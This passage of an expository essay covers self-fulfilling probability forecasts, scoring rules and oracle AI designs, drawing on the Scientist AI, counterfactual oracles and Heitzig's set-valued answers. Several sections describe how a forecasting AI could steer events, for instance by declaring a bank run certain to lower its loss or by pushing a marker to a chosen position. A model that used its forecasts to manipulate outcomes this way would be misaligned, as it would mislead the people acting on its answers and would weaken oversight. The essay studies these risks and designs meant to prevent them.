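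Two further variations would use ideas from the 2026 studies. The first could add to the prompt a record of ten earlier replies, all yes or all no, labelled as the model's own or as another model's. If the answer followed the record under both labels, the model would be copying the prompt rather than drawing on its own history. The second could ask the model why it said yes and use the explanation to predict its replies to the other versions, as Mayne and colleagues did with medical decisions. A model that says it chose yes because yes came first should switch to no when the order is reversed. If it still says yes, the explanation was wrong, even though both of its predictions were right.

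## Probability forecasts and rules for choosing among self-consistent answers

An experiment can show why a language model answers yes to "Will your answer to this question be yes?", but not which answer it ought to give. Either answer has few consequences, so almost any rule for choosing between them would do. The choice matters more when people act on a forecast, as the bank's depositors might, and such forecasts are usually probabilities.

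### How the chance responds to the forecast

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* for some event, and let *f*(*p*) be the event's chance after the announcement. The forecast is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*. For example, a forecast of 30% is self-consistent if the event has a 30% chance once everyone has heard the forecast. A yes/no answer gave us only two inputs to try, but a probability forecast can be any number from 0 to 1.

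The last row of the table below is an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money.

| How the event responds | *f*(*p*) | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.3 | 0.3 only |
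| Like the liar | 1 − *p* | 1/2 only |
| Like the truth-teller | *p* | every number from 0 to 1 |
| Bank run | *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9) | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 |

Reaber's king of Mars executes each prisoner with exactly the probability that the prisoner expects, so *f*(*p*) = *p*. In the liar-like case, the king would instead follow *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, so a prisoner who is 30% confident of being executed would face a 70% chance of it. A prisoner can predict this king correctly by being 50% confident. "Will your answer to this question be no?" has no correct answer because there is no answer halfway between yes and no.

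If *f* is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, there is at least one self-consistent forecast. This is because *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of *f* must meet the line *y* = *p*. A function that jumps may have no self-consistent forecast. For example, the government might rescue a bank only if the forecast chance of failure is 50% or more. If the actual chance of failure is 10% with a rescue and 90% without one, the only possible self-consistent forecasts are 10% and 90%. But a forecast of 10% makes the chance 90%, and a forecast of 90% makes it 10%, so neither is self-consistent.

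### Probabilities for the liar and the truth-teller

Paul Christiano and colleagues did something similar in logic, replacing the truth predicate with a symbol for the probability that a theory gives to each of its own sentences. They mainly require that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions, the theory is certain that it does.

The sentence "My probability is below 1/2" can only have probability exactly 1/2. If its probability were 0.4, the theory would assign probability 1 to the claim that it is below 1/2, and that claim is the sentence itself. If its probability were 0.6, the theory would assign the same claim probability 0. The same argument excludes every value except 1/2. At 1/2, the theory implies only that the probability lies between any fraction below 1/2 and any fraction above it. This doesn't determine whether the sentence is true, so there is no contradiction.

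The sentence "My probability is above 1/2" resembles the truth-teller. If the theory assigned it a probability of 0.6, the theory would be certain of the sentence, so the probability would rise to 1. Similarly, a probability of 0.4 would fall to 0. But 0, 1/2 and 1 all meet the self-consistency requirement, so it doesn't determine which of them the theory should assign.

Reflective oracles give the same results. The program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer has one consistent solution, and the program that follows the answer has three. Allowing probabilities therefore gives the liar a consistent value but increases the number of consistent values for the truth-teller.

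Only three forecasts are self-consistent here because the chance of these events jumps when the forecast passes 1/2. If the chance instead always equals the forecast, as for the king of Mars, every forecast is self-consistent.

### What a forecaster gains from accuracy

One might hope that rewarding accuracy would decide among the self-consistent forecasts. A common measure is the Brier loss, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower loss is better. If the event's real chance is *q*, the average loss is

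*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures how far the forecast is from the real chance. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0 for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *q* = 1/2. A weather forecaster can't change *q*, so the best forecast is *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters who can't influence the event get their best expected score by announcing the real chance.

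In the truth-teller-like case, *q* is always equal to *p*. The first term is therefore 0 for every forecast, and the average loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)

The expected squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.09 for 10% or 90%, and 0 for 0% or 100%. All these forecasts are self-consistent, but a forecaster who wants the lowest error will announce that the event is certain or that it is impossible. These two forecasts are equally accurate, so the forecaster still faces the truth-teller's original choice between true and false.

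In the liar-like case, *q* = 1 − *p*, and the average loss is 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 1/2, the only self-consistent forecast.

In both cases a self-consistent forecast gets the best score, but this is unusual. Suppose *f*(*p*) = 0.6 + 0.25*p*, so a higher forecast makes the event a little more likely. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8.

| Forecast | Real chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
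|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.95 | 0.8375 | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 1.00 | 0.8500 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

The total is lowest for a forecast of 95%, although the event then has a chance of less than 84%. The forecaster accepts some inaccuracy because exaggerating makes the event more predictable. Slightly exaggerating the honest forecast adds almost nothing to the penalty for inaccuracy, which is the square of the error, while the gain in predictability is proportional to the exaggeration. The incentives to be accurate and to make the event predictable favor the same forecast only in special cases, such as when the honest forecast is 1/2, because a small change in the chance then has almost no effect on predictability.

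Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier loss, there is a function like the one above whose only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. They also show that if *f* is drawn at random in a suitably smooth way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0.

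For an event with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But the penalty for a given mistake must be enormously larger at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with this rule might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if we know only a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event.

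Even under the special rules for two outcomes, if there are several self-consistent forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is approximately the highest or the lowest of them. This matters for the newspaper's bank. Under the Brier loss, the self-consistent forecasts of 10% and 90% tie with a loss of 0.09 each. But announcing that a run is certain gives it a 94.6% chance and a loss of 0.054, the lowest possible. A system that accounted for its own influence and aimed only to minimize its loss would therefore announce that a run is certain.

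### Keeping the choice out of the predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Scientist AI" meant to prevent a system from using its forecasts to steer events. The design has two parts. The Predictor is a trained model that estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data. The Scaffold is ordinary code that surrounds the Predictor and controls what is released.

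Their consistency condition for a released forecast *q* about an event *y*, given the context *x*, is

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

Here *Q* is the Predictor's estimate, and "do" means that we set the released forecast ourselves instead of treating it as evidence. If we learned that a well-informed system had announced a 90% risk of failure, we might infer that the bank was in trouble. The "do" excludes that inference and keeps only the effects of the announcement, such as depositors panicking. Otherwise the condition is *f*(*q*) = *q*, and Bengio and colleagues note that several forecasts may satisfy it, or none. If none does, the Scaffold can release one that comes as close as possible. In the government rescue example, that would be a forecast of about 50%, which is 40 percentage points away from the real chance.

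Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold because each question put to the Predictor has a unique answer. "What is the chance of failure if we release 10%?" is a question about a hypothetical event, and so is the same question about 90%. The data and the Predictor's initial assumptions determine both answers. A choice arises only when someone has to decide which forecast to release. If training rewarded the Predictor for what happened after its forecasts went out, it could learn to favor some outcomes over others without anyone having written down that preference. The Scaffold must instead use explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

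One of their examples shows how much the choice of forecast can influence what happens. A marker moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the released forecast but can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4, so every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is self-consistent. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of position 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right makes only correct forecasts, but it steers the marker to position 10 and keeps it nearby.

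To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat futures alike if its initial assumptions don't distinguish them. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so the forecast for a step right from position 5 must equal the forecast for a step left from position −5. This rules out steering to position 10 but, as they acknowledge, not to position 0, which is its own mirror image. They also say that the property is hard to check in a trained system by observing its answers, so for now it is a goal for designers rather than a test.

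Their proposal makes the choice visible but doesn't determine what it should be. Preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm is a reasonable rule for a bank, but it requires a judgment about what counts as harm and gives no guidance when no harm is possible.

### Rules that give one number or none

An example from *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) can be used to compare the possible rules. A founder asks an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if the oracle gave them. If the oracle refuses to answer, her chance of success is 0.4, the baseline.

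The forecast of 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announced slightly less than 0.8, the real chance would be even lower than the announced one, and if it announced slightly more, the real chance would be even higher. Small errors around 0.1 and 0.9 shrink instead.

The oracle could **abstain** whenever more than one forecast is self-consistent. This resembles Kripke's least fixed point, which leaves the truth-teller without a truth value. Abstaining keeps the oracle from choosing among the forecasts, but the founder then doesn't learn that her prospects depend so heavily on what people expect.

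**Answer as if nobody will read the answer.** Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system that does this a counterfactual oracle. It has no reason to manipulate its readers, because it chooses its answer as if it had none. (They also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which limits the amount of information in an answer.)

In the design described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a subsystem occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users, and the oracle always gives the answer that would best predict the future if it were hidden. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes a proposed training method that hides a small, random share of the answers until the outcome is known and updates the model only on those. The model thus learns to predict events that its answers didn't affect.

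In logic programming, the rule "p if p" leaves p false by default because nothing outside the loop supports it. The counterfactual oracle likewise ignores the loop and predicts what would happen if its answer had no effect.

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because the assumption that nobody would read the answer is false once we have read it. He directs this objection at more recent proposals, but it applies here too. The founder would hear the forecast of 0.4, and the real chance would then fall to about 0.31, so the forecast would not apply to her actual situation.

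Whether this is a defect depends on what the forecast is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when we ask about future risks, we want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. A regulator who learns that a bank will probably fail if nobody hears the forecast can step in, and won't mind if the forecast turns out wrong. The founder, however, wants to know her chances as they will be once she and her investors have read the answer.

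Rubi and Johannes identify a different problem, which arises when two companies each have a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but knows that people will read the other's. If both forecast the price of semiconductors, each has to take the other's forecast into account, so the two are in equilibrium only when they have reached a self-consistent forecast. This creates a loop between the oracles, like the one between Kripke's two sentences that each say the other is true, even though the design removed the loop within each oracle. Something similar can happen with a single oracle if its users rephrase a question until they get an answer that nobody has hidden.

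Hiding the answer also doesn't make the question "Will your answer to this question be yes?" less circular, because whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone reading it.

**Randomise.** The oracle could choose one of the self-consistent forecasts at random. Its forecast would then be correct, and no hidden preference could influence the choice. This is like picking one of Kripke's larger fixed points by tossing a coin instead of guessing. But someone must still set the odds, and there is no obvious reason to give the precarious 0.8 the same chance as 0.9. The founder may also object to a coin deciding whether her company will probably fail or probably succeed. If she knew about the coin, she might ignore the forecast, and the function *f* used in the calculation would no longer be right.

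**Iterate from the baseline.** The oracle could start with 0.4, work out what would happen if it announced that number, take the result as its next draft, and continue until the number stops changing. It would make only the final draft public. For the founder, the drafts are approximately

0.40 → 0.31 → 0.23 → 0.17 → 0.14 → 0.12 → … → 0.10

This is revision theory's method of repeatedly correcting a guess, with the baseline as the first guess. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training forecasters by this kind of repeated updating. At each step the system treats the event's chance as fixed and matches it, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The self-consistent forecast it reaches then depends on where it started rather than on which one scores best.

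However, a small difference in the estimated baseline could give the founder the opposite answer. Her drafts would fall to 0.1 from a baseline of 0.79, but rise to 0.9 from a baseline of 0.81.

The four rules return the following, where *a* is the baseline. I assume the chance is the same whether the oracle refuses or nobody reads its answer.

| Rule | *f*(*p*) = *p* | *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* | The startup |
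|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if there are several | no forecast; the chance is *a* | 1/2, which is correct | no forecast; the chance is 0.4 |
| Answer as if unread | *a*, which is correct | *a*, but the chance becomes 1 − *a* | 0.4, but the chance becomes 0.31 |
| Randomise | any number, which is correct | 1/2, which is correct | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, which is correct |
| Iterate from the baseline | *a*, which is correct | alternates between *a* and 1 − *a* | 0.1, which is correct |

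In the truth-teller-like case, two of the rules give the baseline as the forecast, which is correct both before and after people read it. In the liar-like case, iteration never settles unless the baseline is 1/2, just as the liar sentence never settles under revision.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig thinks it is acceptable for an oracle to influence people, since they consult it in order to act on its answers. He worries that an oracle with several self-consistent forecasts to choose from could learn to use the choice for its own ends. He proposes to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities computed by a rule fixed in advance.

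Let *C* be the set the oracle reports, and let *f*(*C*) be the event's chance once it has reported *C*. The empty set, ∅, stands for refusing to answer, so *f*(∅) is the baseline. An obvious requirement is that *f*(*C*) should be a member of *C*, but Heitzig gives three reasons why this is too weak:

- **There is no smallest answer.** The set containing only 0.1 meets the requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9. They have no members in common, so we would have to choose between them.
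- **People can narrow the answer down.** If the oracle reports "0.1 or 0.9", the founder may decide to believe 0.9 and act accordingly. The requirement covers only her reaction to the whole set.
- **The useless answer always passes.** Every chance is between 0 and 1, so an oracle could report the whole range every time.

He therefore requires *C* to contain exactly the chances that could result if the reader adopted some part of *C* and acted on it:

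*C* = { *f*(*C′*) : *C′* is a subset of *C* }

Every number in the answer results from some reading of it, and no reading can make the answer wrong. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every acceptable answer includes the baseline.

To find the smallest acceptable answer, let *F*(*C*) be the set on the right-hand side of the equation. The acceptable answers are the fixed points of *F*. If we add numbers to *C*, it has more subsets, so *F*(*C*) keeps all its members and may gain more. Kripke's construction relied on this same property, monotonicity. Because *F* is monotone, a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that it has a least fixed point.

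We can also build the answer up from the empty set, as Kripke did, by applying *F* repeatedly. The first application gives the set containing only the baseline, which is 0.4 for the founder. Her reaction to 0.4 adds 0.31, and her reactions to 0.31 and to the pair of numbers add more. These numbers approach 0.1 without reaching it, so Heitzig includes the limit as a final step, much as Kripke pools all his finite stages at stage ω. This completes the answer as long as small changes in the reported set have only small effects on the founder.

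To calculate the rest, Heitzig assumes that a founder given a set of numbers responds to the middle of its range, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance of success back towards 0.4. The least answer then consists of all the numbers from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below 0.8 and can't cross it.

An answer with isolated points is awkward to use, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. For the founder, the smallest such answer is the range from 0.1 to 0.4. He proves that, under certain assumptions, the interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that iteration would reach. The main assumption is that for any reported range, at least one number within it would cause a reaction at least as extreme if reported alone. The founder's response to uncertainty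 violates this assumption, but the result still holds for her.

One possible objection to the least answer is that it favours self-consistent forecasts near the baseline. The founder would never hear that, if everyone expected her to succeed, her prospects would be good. Heitzig therefore offers an "even-handed" variant, which is the smallest acceptable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the founder, this is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Like supervaluation, this variant keeps all the candidates instead of picking one.

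Heitzig says that choosing between the two variants is a real decision and leaves open which is better. A person makes this choice once, in advance, for all questions. He also suggests that his method could supply the rule that Bengio and colleagues need for their Scaffold, although a Scaffold releases a single forecast and his method returns a set.

The method is still a mathematical proposal, and estimating *f* would be very difficult in practice. The oracle needs estimates of how people would react to every set it might report, but it observes only their reaction to the one it does report. An error in these estimates could exclude a chance that belongs in the answer or include one that doesn't.

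### Applying the construction to *f*(*p*) = *p*

We can work out the truth-teller-like case ourselves from Heitzig's definitions, given that announcing a single number *p* makes the chance *p* and refusing to answer makes it *a*.

1. Start with the empty set. Its only subset is itself, and the reaction to it is *a*. So *F*(∅) = {*a*}.
2. The subsets of {*a*} are ∅ and {*a*}. The reaction to ∅ is *a*, and the reaction to {*a*} is also *a*. So *F*({*a*}) = {*a*}, and the process stops.

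The least answer is the baseline, the chance of the event without a forecast. If the startup's chance of success always equaled the forecast, and was 0.4 without one, the oracle would report 0.4. Any other forecast would also be correct, and the oracle reports 0.4 only because the process started there.

The even-handed variant must include every self-consistent forecast. Every number from 0 to 1 is self-consistent, so the answer is the whole range [0, 1].

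In the liar-like case, if the oracle may report only intervals and people react to the midpoint *m*, the resulting chance is 1 − *m*. Both variants then return the interval between *a* and 1 − *a*. With a baseline of 0.4, this is 0.4 to 0.6, which includes the self-consistent forecast of 1/2.

| Case | Least answer | Even-handed answer |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*p*) = *p* | the baseline *a* alone | 0 to 1 |
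| *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, intervals only | between *a* and 1 − *a* | between *a* and 1 − *a* |
| The startup, intervals only | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

So the oracle gives an exact number in the truth-teller-like case and a range in the liar-like case, while Kripke's least fixed point gives neither sentence a value. But "least" means different things in the two constructions. Kripke's least fixed point has the fewest sentences on its lists, so it is the least informative. Heitzig's least set has the fewest numbers in it, and a forecast that allows fewer numbers is more informative. The even-handed answer of [0, 1], by contrast, is as uninformative as a gap.

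### Why refusing to answer is not a gap

Kripke's and Heitzig's constructions also differ in what they get from starting with nothing. Kripke's learner starts with empty lists, so she has no grounds for asserting or denying the truth-teller, and her silence doesn't give her any. When an oracle says nothing, the event still has some chance of happening. That chance, *f*(∅), is the first number in Heitzig's construction and a member of every acceptable answer.

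The oracle's refusal to answer can also affect the event. If a widely used system answers questions about every bank except one, that bank's depositors may well conclude that something is wrong. Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold withholds a forecast if releasing it would increase the predicted risk of harm too much compared with withholding it. They say that this assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis.

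There is therefore more than one baseline. The chance of a bank run may be 5% if nobody asks the oracle, 5% if it answers and nobody reads the answer, and 20% if it publicly refuses to answer. The counterfactual oracle uses the chance when nobody reads the answer, and Heitzig's construction uses the chance after a refusal. If publishing any forecast made the chance of a run equal to that forecast, the two methods would return 5% and 20%, and either forecast would be correct.

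Rubi and Johannes discuss another starting point, in which an oracle could replace every reference to its own forecast with a fixed guess about what it would say. It would then get one definite answer without searching for a self-consistent one. They call this a "unique grounded prediction", but it isn't grounded in Kripke's sense, because it traces back to the guess and not to a fact about the event. If *f*(*p*) = *p* and the guess is 30%, the oracle will announce 30%. They point out that the method doesn't settle which guess to use.

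The same thing happens with yes/no questions. If a system refuses to answer "Will your answer to this question be yes?", it has not answered yes, so the correct answer is no. Heitzig's construction therefore starts with "no" and stops there, because answering no makes "no" correct. With the question "Will you avoid answering no to this question?", the system is right whether it says yes or no, since saying yes avoids answering no and saying no does not. Refusing also avoids answering no, so the construction starts with "yes" and stops there.

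The two questions have the same correct answer if the system says yes or no, but different correct answers if it refuses. A rule that starts from the refusal therefore answers no to one and yes to the other. The rule leaves the system no choice, so whoever words the question can determine the answer.
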